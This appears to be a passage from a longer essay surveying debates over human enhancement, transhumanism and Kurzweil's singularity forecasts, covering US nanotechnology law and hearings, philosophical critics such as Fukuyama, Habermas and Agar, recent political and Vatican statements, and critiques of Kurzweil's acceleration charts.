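American officials were meanwhile promoting the same mixture of technologies that had alarmed Joy. In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, edited a report called *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. It grew out of a workshop that the Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored, and it proposed combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science to improve human abilities. Contributors looked forward to fast direct links between brains and machines, and the editors thought the century could end in world peace and universal prosperity. Transhumanists had been making such promises for years.

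Congress took up the subject in a bill to fund nanotechnology research. On 9 April 2003 the House Committee on Science heard four witnesses, including Kurzweil and Winner. The briefing paper in the hearing record, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003), summarized Joy's essay and noted that many experts thought it belonged in science fiction. The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said he did not fear grey goo but worried that the debate itself might turn into grey goo.

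The witnesses disagreed about which danger deserved funding. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, wanted research on the tiny particles already in products such as cosmetics, because they could enter the body and scientists knew little about their long-term effects. She pointed out that the government's list of nanotechnology goals included no self-replicating machines. Kurzweil called self-replication the real controversy, though he considered engineered germs the more immediate threat. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to found, asked for a panel of unbiased physicists to settle whether molecular manufacturing was possible. She also warned that if the democracies held back, they would be disarming unilaterally.

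Winner attacked the assumption that the technology was coming anyway. He told the committee that promoters often call a change inevitable, which leaves everyone else nothing to discuss. Vinge had been suspicious of that word for similar reasons. At the same hearing as Winner, however, Kurzweil said there was no choice but to guide nanotechnology, and Peterson called it inexorable. Winner asked whether taxpayers should fund attempts to create a race of posthumans, which he called "ghoulish". He did not trust professional ethicists to object, because he thought bioethicists rarely say no. He proposed that panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as juries are, hear the experts and write recommendations.

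By his own account, Winner (2003) was the only witness to question the basic case for the spending. He lost that argument, but the House added his smaller proposal for citizens panels to the bill, as he reported a month later in the post *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* (Winner, 2003).

### What the law required

President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (U.S. Congress, 2003) on 3 December 2003. Section 2 lists the activities of a national research programme, which include ensuring that societal concerns are considered as nanotechnology develops. Those concerns include its possible use in "enhancing human intelligence and in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The section lists four ways to consider these concerns: a research programme, work on ethics at the new nanotechnology centres,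 closer ties between that work and the laboratory science, and public discussions such as citizens' panels.

Section 5 of the 2003 nanotechnology law ordered a one-time study of whether the country needed standards or strategies for developing nanotechnology responsibly. The section listed six topics, including self-replicating machines, their release into nature, the enhancement of human intelligence, and artificial intelligence.

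Congress did write both enhancement and superhuman AI into federal law in 2003, but it asked only that people study the ethical questions they raise. The clause does not predict that either will happen, and it gives no agency the power to stop a project. Joy had asked people to limit research, but the rest of the Act promotes it. The Act directs the programme to secure American leadership in nanotechnology and to get products to market faster. It authorizes about $3.7 billion over four years, with less than 1% going to the Environmental Protection Agency.

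The study went to the National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies, whose *Statement of Task* (National Research Council) repeats the Act's instructions. The Council published its review in 2006 as *A Matter of Size*. Congress had asked whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules join up by themselves, was feasible, which was not quite the question Peterson wanted answered. The reviewers found self-assembly feasible for simple materials and devices, but thought nobody could yet predict how well more ambitious molecular manufacturing would work. Their main conclusion on responsible development was about Colvin's subject, the health and environmental risks of nanomaterials, which they said nobody could yet assess rigorously.

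The public paid more attention to enhancement than the reviewers did. The National Science Foundation funded a centre at Arizona State University to study nanotechnology in society. In 2008 the centre brought together 74 citizens at six sites around the country to discuss nanotechnology and human enhancement. They wanted public money to go to treating disease before enhancing healthy people, and they worried about who would have access. These discussions were close to what Winner had asked for, except that Congress did not have to act on the results.

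The Act's spending authority ran out after the 2008 fiscal year, but many of its provisions have no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST, 2023) recommended ending the Act or substantially revising it because nanotechnology had become an established field. The council did not base this recommendation on any answer to the questions about superhuman intelligence.

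### Nordmann's objection and Roache's reply

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who wrote a European expert group's 2004 response to Roco and Bainbridge, thought that ethicists should not spend their time on such questions. His 2007 paper *If and Then* described a recurring pattern in writing about nanotechnology and enhancement. An author begins with an "if", a technology that might someday exist, and continues with a "then", a consequence that needs attention now. The reader stops asking whether the technology will ever exist.

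One of Nordmann's examples is immortality. If people could ever abolish ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. But people can easily drop the "if" and accuse anyone who doubts the research today of being complicit in killing, which treats a doubt about the science as a moral failing. Joy's argument has the same weakness where he moves from faster chips to intelligent robots and then asks how humanity will survive them.

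Nordmann also argued that people have a limited capacity for ethical concern, and that attention to incredible futures leaves less for what is already happening. The 2003 hearing lends him some support. According to the hearing's briefing paper, the National Science Foundation had invited research on the social effects of nanotechnology in 2001 but funded none of it. Consumers were already using the particles Colvin described when Congress listed self-replicating machines among the subjects for study. But the reviewers ended up concentrating on materials, so speculative topics did not crowd out present ones in their review.

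In *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), the philosopher Rebecca Roache accepted that attention is limited but denied that speculation was the problem. She argued that ethicists who avoided speculative cases would leave scientists without guidance until a technology had arrived, and would have to abandon some of the most important projects in ethics. She thought people should focus their concern where it protects or produces the most value, and that this will sometimes mean considering an unlikely scenario. For example, a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 10,000.

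Roache's principle is sound, and it fixes the problem Nordmann found, because an author who multiplies by the probability cannot drop the "if". But it requires a reliable probability. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. These estimates come from personal judgment, and when the stakes are as high as extinction, almost any estimate will make the scenario look urgent.

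The Act's list of study topics shows how hard the choice is in practice. In 2003 self-replicating nanomachines and superhuman AI both looked like incredible futures. The nanomachines still do, but there are now public calls to halt AI. Following Nordmann's advice would have avoided some wasted effort on nanomachines but also discouraged early work on AI. Roache's advice would have kept both on the list, but an official would still have had to guess how to divide a budget between them.

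## The objection that enhancement would destroy human nature and equality

Joy feared that new technologies would kill people. Other critics of enhancement worried that people would survive, perhaps with longer and healthier lives, but lose something they ought to have kept. Most of these critics' arguments did not depend on a singularity, because the change they feared could happen gradually, through individual prescriptions and decisions about embryos. Showing that no intelligence explosion will happen is therefore not enough to answer them.

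### Fukuyama on equal rights

In 2004 the magazine Foreign Policy asked eight writers which idea would most threaten humanity's welfare if people embraced it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism, and thought that equality might be its first victim. His argument, in *Transhumanism* (2004), runs roughly as follows:

1. People have equal rights because they share a human essence, which matters more than any difference in skin colour, beauty or even intelligence.
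2. Transhumanists aim to modify that essence.
3. If they succeed, people will lose the ground on which they now claim equal rights.

Fukuyama had developed the idea in his 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future*, where he called the essence "Factor X". He thought it came from all the typical human traits in combination, not from any single trait such as reason or language.

Fukuyama's 2004 essay never mentions the singularity. He saw the danger in small changes that each look reasonable, and thought a sudden conversion to transhumanism was unlikely. Mood-altering drugs and genetic screening come out of ordinary medical research, and people might accept one after another without noticing the moral harm. He also asked whether anyone could hold back if some people moved ahead, a point Vinge had already made about governments.

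In *Transhumanism*, a reply to Fukuyama, Bostrom (2004) objected that Fukuyama's argument needed three assumptions: that a human essence exists, that only beings who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. The third assumption looks weak even on Fukuyama's own account. If the essence outweighs the large differences in intelligence that already exist, it is hard to see why a pill that made people somewhat cleverer would destroy it.

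In *Transhumanism*, Ronald Bailey, a science writer for the libertarian magazine Reason, rejected the link between rights and biology. He argued that liberal societies already give equal rights to people of very different abilities, and that enhanced people would still be moral beings whom the law could hold responsible.

Bailey is right about how the law works, but Fukuyama also worried about what people would be willing to believe. As Fukuyama himself points out, Americans in 1776 denied equal rights to women and black people. They had the same human nature as the men in charge, so a shared nature doesn't protect anyone by itself. The men in charge justified excluding them by citing biological differences that were irrelevant or imaginary. If some people really were much more capable than others, anyone who wanted to exclude the rest would have a better excuse.

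The sociologist James Hughes, author of the transhumanist book *Citizen Cyborg*, went further than Bailey and separated rights from species altogether. CBC Network's *The Trouble with Transhumanism* (2006) reports that Hughes used the term "human racism" for the belief that we have equal moral status merely because we are human. He thought full rights should belong to self-aware beings. This rule would protect an enhanced person or a conscious machine, but it would give newborn babies and people with severe dementia a weaker claim. The article says the technology for a posthuman species will probably never exist, but it still calls transhumanism dangerous because of this view of human worth.

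Fukuyama also argued that our good and bad traits are linked. He thought that people without aggression could not defend themselves and that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, so nobody could foresee all the effects of changing one trait. This is a good reason to be careful but a weaker reason to give up enhancement, because researchers could find that some traits are easier to separate than others.

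### Limits and the designed child

The environmental writer Bill McKibben worried about what enhancement would do to the meaning of a person's life. In *Enough* (2003) he uses his own sport, long-distance running, as an example. Finishing a marathon means something because the runner has struggled against the limits of her body. If her parents had bought her a better heart and lungs before she was born, she could not be sure how much of the achievement was hers. McKibben argues that people find meaning by striving within limits they did not choose, and that genetic engineering would replace those limits with product specifications. He concludes that people in rich countries should recognize that they already have enough.

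He also expected parents to get caught in an arms race. Genetic upgrades would keep improving, so a child engineered one year would be out of date a few years later, like an old version of Windows.

Unlike Fukuyama's essay, *Enough* discusses robots and nanotechnology at length, and McKibben treats forecasts like Kurzweil's as a serious threat. But his argument about meaning applies to the first engineered runner, even if machines never become intelligent.

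One difficulty for McKibben's argument is that people don't earn their natural talents any more than they would earn enhancements, yet we still admire gifted runners. He also needs to explain why the early twenty-first century is the right place to stop. An American born in 1900 could expect to live about 47 years, and a writer at the time might have argued that this was long enough.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had a better explanation of why natural talent differs from design. *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, starts from the premise that free and equal people must be able to see themselves as authoring their own lives. Upbringing doesn't prevent this, because a child whose parents push her to play the violin can argue with them and eventually give it up, but she can't argue with a genome they chose to make her musical. The relationship is also permanently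 unequal, since the child can never design her parents in return. Habermas concluded that parents should not select traits to enhance a child, but he accepted intervention against serious disease, where they can reasonably presume the child would consent.

Defenders of enhancement reply that a child has no say in the genes she gets by chance either, and that a better memory or a stronger immune system would widen her choices. Habermas anticipated part of this reply. He thought parents could not know whether even a good memory would benefit their child in the life she went on to lead. That's true, but parents also have to guess when they choose a school, and a school can shape a child in ways she never fully undoes. His argument is strongest when parents choose a trait to suit a particular plan for the child. It would apply even if only one child were designed and she had no superhuman abilities.

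### A treaty against a new species

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, came closest to predicting a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. The three health-law scholars argued that cloning would lead people to try to engineer better children, and that success would create a new species or subspecies. These posthumans would probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary humans might kill them first to prevent this. Annas and colleagues therefore called species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

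They proposed a "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species". Countries that signed it would have to criminalize starting a pregnancy by cloning, or with an embryo or reproductive cells with deliberate heritable alterations. They would also have to regulate fertility clinics, and no country could opt out of individual provisions. The convention was meant to shift the burden of proof to scientists, who would have to persuade the world to change the law before going ahead. The convention's proponents thought the medical dangers to the children justified a ban even without the argument about genocide.

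The draft would not have covered most of the routes to superhuman intelligence on Vinge's list. It would not have stopped an adult from taking a drug or getting a brain implant, or a company from building an intelligent machine.

Bostrom answered the prediction of conflict in his 2005 paper *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. He expected a continuum of people with different enhancements, overlapping with the unenhanced, rather than two distinct camps. He added that the tallest 90% of people could already band together and kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. He argued that a well-organized society can contain many groups able to exterminate the others.

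The example shows that power alone does not cause a massacre. But height has rarely been a political identity, and people have enslaved others who were no less able than themselves. The risk of violence from enhancement would depend a lot on whether it followed existing divisions of class, nation or race. Annas and colleagues describe a plausible way a disaster could start, but they go too far in calling genocide predictable.

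Public access might prevent such a division. Hughes wanted governments to make enhancements safe and available to everyone, much as many provide medicine. Annas and colleagues dismissed equal access as "pie in the sky", on the grounds that fewer than 10% of the world's people had access to contemporary medical care. If access spread as slowly as it has for expensive medicine, several generations of rich children could benefit first.

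Another objection to the treaty was that everyone would have a reason to break it. Annas and colleagues had borrowed their forecast of a split between the "GenRich" and the "naturals" from the biologist Lee Silver, who thought markets and ambitious parents would make the technology unstoppable. Gregory Stock, who favours heritable modification, thought each country would have an economic incentive to break the treaty and capture the business.

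No such treaty exists, but the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing (2020)* counted more than 50 countries whose laws or regulations restricted heritable editing, including 29 that had ratified a binding European convention. Stock's prediction of a rush to defect therefore looks too confident, though these rules have not been tested by a safe enhancement that millions of parents wanted. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature*, notes that many critics of genetic enhancement focus on fairness and parent-child relations, and cites Annas and colleagues for the claim that enhancement endangers the species.

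### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that a lot of opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, a preference for the way things are simply because they are that way. In *The Reversal Test* (2006) they suggested asking people who think it would be bad to increase something whether it would be good to decrease it. People who think both changes would be bad are claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and they should be able to explain why.

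A critic might think that a safe treatment that slightly raised everyone's intelligence would make the world worse. The same critic probably doesn't want to make everyone slightly less intelligent either, and so must believe that human intelligence happens to be at the best level it could have reached. That would be a surprising coincidence, because natural selection favours traits that help people leave descendants, and has no tendency to produce the level of intelligence that makes people happiest or best at running a society.

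The critic might reply that the present level isn't ideal, but that changing it would be too disruptive. Bostrom and Ord extended the example to answer this. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors offer a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and people accept it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will recover and they will be more intelligent than ever before. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this, yet someone who objects to higher intelligence, or to the disruption of acquiring it, seems to have a reason to add it.

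The test is a good reply to McKibben's claim that we already have enough, at least where he objects to the level itself. It is a much weaker reply to Habermas, who objects to parents making the choice for a child, whatever level they choose. It also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, so it can't settle the worry about a genetic upper class.

### Agar's answer to Kurzweil

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, gives one reason the human level might be special. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would raise important abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans. His main premise is that the value of some experiences depends on what kind of being has them. Human friendships, sports and novels suit creatures with roughly our abilities. A person who could absorb a novel in a second might get nothing from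 it, or from conversations with old friends. Such a person might enjoy life immensely, but Agar argues that we have reason to care about the human goods we would lose.

On this view, the critic has no coincidence to explain, because the present level seems right to us as a result of the attachments we formed around it. Other beings could reasonably prefer their own level.

Agar also confronts the singularity more directly than the other critics here. He devotes two chapters to Kurzweil and asks whether anyone should accept the future Kurzweil describes, including copying human minds into computers. His answer works like Pascal's wager. The philosopher John Searle holds that running a program is not enough to produce a conscious mind. If Searle is right, a person who has her mind copied and her brain destroyed is dead, even if the copy talks like a conscious person. If he is wrong, she gains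 extra abilities. But the excellent medicine of Kurzweil's future would let her expect a long and healthy life without them, so Agar thinks the gain is not worth the risk of death.

The wager is convincing for a healthy person with good alternatives, but less so for someone who will otherwise die next week. Its strength also depends on how likely Searle is to be right and how much better the uploaded life would be.

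Agar's case, unlike Fukuyama's, depends on drastic change. If radical enhancement proves impossible, Agar has nothing to reject. Gradual change creates a different problem for him. Each generation might accept a moderate enhancement and adjust its friendships and novels to match, until its descendants were radically enhanced without anyone having chosen radical enhancement. Agar would have to say which step people should refuse, even though it would seem modest to those taking it.

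Bostrom argued in his 2005 paper that human and posthuman dignity are compatible. He distinguished dignity as moral status, which gives a person a claim to respect, from dignity as a quality of character, such as nobility or composure. He thought posthumans could have both kinds without taking either away from humans. This answers the claim that posthumans would necessarily be degraded, but Agar can agree with it and still not want to become posthuman.

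### From human nature to American politics

People have since used these arguments in disputes over AI. On 4 September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told the National Conservatism Conference that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". His office published the main passages as *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025).

Hawley argued that the American republic depends on the worth and liberty of the common man. He said that transhumanists reject that worth because they despise ordinary human limits, and that AI threatens that liberty because it gives more power to people who already have too much. He warned of a new caste system in which genetically modified "perfect" humans rule over imperfect ones with AI's help. He spoke of superintelligence and of people who hope to live forever in the cloud, but never used the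 word "singularity". The harms he described at length were unemployment, surveillance and chatbots that endanger children.

Hawley's evidence for the contempt came largely from Julian Huxley, a biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Hawley quoted Huxley's remark that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and took it to mean that only an elite would be improved. Huxley supported eugenics, so the suspicion has some basis. But in the same essay he wrote that humanity can transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", and Hughes's programme of public provision contradicts Hawley's claim that transhumanism is elitist by definition.

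The link between AI and a genetic caste is also weak, since a company can replace truck drivers with software without modifying anyone's genes. Hawley said that AI was fulfilling transhumanist goals whatever its supporters believed, which makes their beliefs largely irrelevant to the harm. None of his proposals restricts enhancement, and someone who had never heard of transhumanism could support them all. He wanted to reserve driving and most other jobs for humans, let people sue over the use of their data, have the government inspect the most advanced AI systems, and protect children from harmful chatbots. He also wanted Congress to leave the states free to regulate.

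Some conservatives thought he had picked the wrong target. The American Conservative called it silly to treat transhumanism as conservatism's main enemy, saying it was a fringe idea whose importance conservatives exaggerated.

Congress paid the subject only occasional attention. Hendrix (2025), in *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on "AI Regulation"*, describes a House hearing on 21 May 2025 at which Republicans mostly attacked Europe's AI law and talked about staying ahead of China. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, raised enhancement at a separate House Oversight Committee hearing. According to Raw Story's *'Superhumans' are 'real concern'*, she warned that wealthy people might become "superhumans" by having chips put in their brains. She said people were playing a dangerous game because they are not gods, but she also worried that another country would control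 the world if it invented an AI superweapon first. Together, those fears recreate the race Vinge described, in which people who dread the technology still feel they have to build it.

### The Vatican on surpassing the human

Unlike Hawley, the Catholic Church's International Theological Commission distinguishes transhumanists, who want to perfect the human form, from posthumanists in the strict sense, who deny that there is any human form worth preserving and would dissolve the boundary between people and machines. In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), published with Pope Leo XIV's approval, the Commission calls transhumanism naive and arrogant, and posthumanism a form of escapism that devalues humanity.

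The Commission holds that the wish to exceed human limits belongs to human nature, and it objects only when surpassing the human means replacing or suppressing it. In its view, Christians become more than human through the gift of God's grace, whereas transhumanists hope to manufacture that result. It asks whether the dream of a superhuman phase might lead to a "subhuman" condition instead, partly because in these dreams people are isolated individuals whose future is left to markets that often harm them.

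The document discusses something close to the singularity in its passage on AI with general, human-like abilities. It calls that goal still far off, but warns that if people weaken or abandon their own intelligence, the consequences could escape human control. People might then ask AI to manage the problems AI had created, in a cycle they could not reverse. Kaczynski described much the same loss of control through dependence. The Commission's criticism of transhumanism does not depend on such AI ever being developed.

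Pope Leo XIV (2026) took up the same themes in a more authoritative kind of text, the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. He places transhumanism and posthumanism among the narratives behind the promises of AI, and presents grace and Christian humanism as the authentic way to be "more than human".

### Torres and the charge of human replacement

The philosopher Émile Torres accuses some technologists of accepting, or even wanting, the replacement of humanity. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements have common roots in eugenics and share a vision of a vast posthuman civilization, and that this vision drives much of the race to build AI. The people and ideas grouped under the label are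 connected, but some of these people disagree about whether anyone should be building superintelligence now.

*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) begins with an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk did not say what should happen to people afterwards, but his metaphor implies they would have no further purpose.

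Torres makes a similar charge against the writer Scott Alexander, with less support. In an open letter, Alexander asked for scientists to have the time and resources to make superintelligence safe, and said that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres calls him a "pro-extinctionist", even though the plan Torres describes has the superintelligence transform only people who want it to. Other critics came closer to what Alexander wrote when they said he preferred human *disempowerment*, meaning that people would survive and live well but no longer run the world.

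These are different outcomes, and a person could reasonably fear one without the others. Killing everyone is wrong on almost any view. If people voluntarily became digital beings until no biological humans remained, the dispute would be the one between Bostrom and Agar. A world in which contented humans have handed power to machines raises a question about self-government, and Torres has a strong point here. Torres says that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want superintelligence to take over. Even if the true figure is much lower, a small group would be making an irreversible choice for everyone else. Torres also suggests that the transition could provoke conflict, and says explicitly that this is a prediction, not a call for violence. Annas and colleagues expected war because each side would fear the other, but the conflict Torres describes could begin earlier, while humans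 are still arguing about whether to hand over power.

Hawley and Torres share little politically, but both object to a few rich people deciding humanity's future. Annas and colleagues similarly held that no scientist or company has the right to redesign the species, and wanted a body representing everyone on Earth to decide. This shared concern has made some unusual alliances possible. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) describes Hawley attacking the AI giants at a labour union's convention. But the left is divided over enhancement, since Hughes wants the public to share in it.

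The critics disagree about where human equality comes from. Annas and colleagues base human rights on membership of one species, so a new species would threaten the basis for those rights. Hawley, in a speech his office published as *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, said that the Creator gives people their rights, and the Commission calls human dignity a gift that nobody has earned or constructed. On the religious view, an enhanced person and her unenhanced neighbour would still have equal worth, even though enhancement could make people stop respecting it.

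## Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a merger with machines by 2045

Agar asked whether anyone should accept the future Kurzweil describes, which is a separate question from whether it will arrive. Kurzweil's case that it will arrive depends mostly on graphs. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a future period when technical change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects that by the end of the 2020s computers will pass the Turing test, conversing so well that judges can't tell them from people, and he dates the singularity to 2045.

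### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that progress keeps getting faster because of a feedback loop, which he called the "law of accelerating returns": an evolutionary process uses the methods from one stage to create the next. Biological evolution took billions of years to get past simple cells. Eventually it produced a species that makes tools, and people use each generation of tools to make the next. For example, he pointed out in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that engineers designed the first computers on paper and now design them on computers. Success also attracts money, so the growth rate itself rises.

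Kurzweil thinks technological growth continues because a new method, which he calls a paradigm, takes over when the old one runs out. His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. These machines spanned five successive paradigms: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 but the wider trend to continue.

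People can measure speed per dollar, but Kurzweil's broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, is much harder to check. He concludes from it that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. You can reproduce his figure by counting ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, which comes to 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start of each decade, the total is about 14,800, though neither total means much without a definition of a year of progress.

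In *Appendix L*, Bess argues that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if we take it literally. Kurzweil says that people would make another twenty years of progress in fourteen years, by 2014, and then the same again in seven. If every step took half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps would fit in before 2028. But Kurzweil's rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the next steps would take about four years and then about three, and growth would stay finite.

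To forecast human-level AI from faster chips, Kurzweil needed to estimate the brain's computing power. Kurzweil (2006) explains in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that he chose 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, the top of the range that four methods gave him. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and $1,000 computers to reach it by around 2020. He also expected detailed brain scans to let researchers copy the brain's methods and build good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

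Kurzweil predicts that people will then merge with machines through billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, which will travel through the brain's capillaries and connect neurons to computers. He expects the biological part of a person's intelligence to stay roughly fixed while the machine part at least doubles every year and eventually does nearly all the thinking.

Kurzweil chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He picked the figure of a billion himself, and using a thousand or a trillion instead would have moved the date earlier or later, respectively.

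### Why Kurzweil calls the machines human

Kurzweil doesn't think this would be the end of humanity. He writes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". One of his reasons is that people will have designed the machines, or their ancestors, and filled them with human knowledge. Another is that he defines our species as the one that tries to go beyond its limits. He also believes that a person is a pattern of information. The particles in your body change within weeks while the pattern continues, so he sees no reason it could not continue in other materials.

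The first two reasons offer little comfort. People also design harmful things, such as bombs, and a machine that killed everyone and then explored the galaxy would fit his definition of humanity. The claim about patterns matters more because it implies that people alive now could survive the change, but Agar's wager casts doubt on that claim.

Some people would choose to stay as they are. In one of the book's imaginary dialogues, a woman called Molly worries that she will become the machines' revered pet. Kurzweil compares her protection to people's efforts to save the rain forest, but this doesn't reassure her. He then argues that the whole biosphere contains less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so the machines would lose almost nothing by preserving it. That is a decent answer to the fear that they would need our resources, but it doesn't show that they would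 bother to preserve the biosphere. People have let many species die out that they could have saved with little effort.

Kurzweil takes the dangers seriously, including engineered diseases, self-replicating nanomachines and unfriendly AI. He wrote in 2001 that progress "will literally get out of our control" and that people would lose the illusion that they could pull the plug. In 2005 he added that the singularity would amplify our ability to act on "destructive inclinations". His main defence against unfriendly AI is to strengthen values such as liberty and tolerance, because he expects machines that develop within our society to reflect its values.

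Kurzweil accepts much of Vinge's warning about control, at least for people who don't merge with machines, but disputes that the result will be a catastrophe. His optimism depends on the machines acquiring our tolerance without our destructive inclinations, and he gives no method for ensuring this.

### The milestone chart

The book's best-known graph, "Countdown to Singularity", plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, and the time between events shrinks from two billion years to fourteen.

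In *The Singularity*, Kevin Drum (2005) noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that inventions as important as agriculture should have been arriving about a week apart.

Kevin Kelly explained why in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. A chart like this points to "now" whenever someone draws it. Suppose that one person in 1800 and another in 2026 each list four turning points, at the same distances from their own time:

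| Years before the present | Date for the person in 1800 | Date for the person in 2026 | Years to the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 8200 BC | about 8000 BC | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1026 | 900 |
| 100 | 1700 | 1926 | 90 |
| 10 | 1790 | 2016 | none yet |

Each gap is nine-tenths of the event's distance from the present, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. If the pattern continues, the next events fall one year ago, then five weeks ago, then four days ago, with infinitely many before today. The person in 1800 would therefore conclude that the singularity was due in 1800. (Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart in that year. Franklin had died in 1790, but any of his younger friends would do.)

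Kurzweil replied that extending the line is "utterly invalid". He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past, and that a forecast would need an ordinary time axis. He also agreed that the singularity is not a single event, and said he was thinking of a black hole's event horizon, which is hard to see past, rather than a point of infinite growth. This is a fair reply to Drum, though Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out that a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" clearly suggests that the present is special.

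The chart doesn't support a steady doubling every decade either. If the gap between major events had always halved every ten years, the gap a thousand years ago would have been about a million trillion trillion (2<sup>100</sup>) times today's. Kurzweil can answer that the doubling used to be slower, but he would then need a source other than the chart for the present rate.

Kelly's objection doesn't show that the present is ordinary, as Kurzweil explained using the growth of the Internet. On a logarithmic graph, growth from 10,000 computers to 80,000 looks the same as growth from 10 million to 80 million, but only a few thousand scientists noticed the first, while the second changed daily life. Growth can therefore cross thresholds in its effects on the world even though an exponential curve has no special point. Finding these thresholds requires looking at what the technology does.

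The biologist PZ Myers accused Kurzweil of selecting events that fit his argument. Kurzweil's chart treats the arrival of mammals, then primates, then apes as steps towards the computer, but Myers pointed out that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions, so it would fit the same pattern for the first few billion years. World of Weird Things' *Ray Kurzweil’s Exponential Mythology* (2009) criticised the chart for including the personal computer but leaving out the Moon landing.

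Kurzweil had anticipated this charge in the book. He combined 15 lists of key events, from sources that include the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. The lists are good evidence that he didn't rig his own. But their compilers were all modern people who knew far more about recent history than about the distant past, and most people find the story of their own species more interesting than that of others. These shared biases would make the lists agree with one another. A better test would count events by a rule fixed in advance.

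### S-curves, patents and the complexity brake

The physicist Theodore Modis compiled two of those 15 lists and grouped the events into 28 milestones that Kurzweil reproduced, but he rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) recalls thinking he had discovered the subject himself, then finding that a "cult" had grown up around it.

Modis's main objection is that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. Growth usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis calculates that when a curve reaches what Kurzweil calls its "knee", where growth seems about to explode, the growth still to come is only about ten times the growth so far.

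Kurzweil agrees that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but thinks that when one levels off, the next continues the growth. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity Extended*, answers that a chain of S-curves has slow periods between the curves. He may be right in general, although the changes from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors don't seem to have interrupted the growth of computing for long. The principle that growth must end also doesn't establish when it will end, and a curve could level off just below human intelligence or a million times above it.

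Modis made a checkable forecast in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He says that an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His S-curve put the next one around 2033. The missing milestones are a problem for the exponential version, but somebody has to decide what counts as a milestone. Historians might one day date one to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, and nobody in 2012 could have been sure of that. The test therefore has the same selection problem that Myers found in the chart.

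In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, looked for acceleration in a much longer list of about 7,200 innovations, taken from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number of innovations by world population and found that the rate peaked in 1873. American patents per person peaked in 1915. Kurzweil dismissed the list as arbitrary. Myers made roughly the same criticism of Kurzweil's list.
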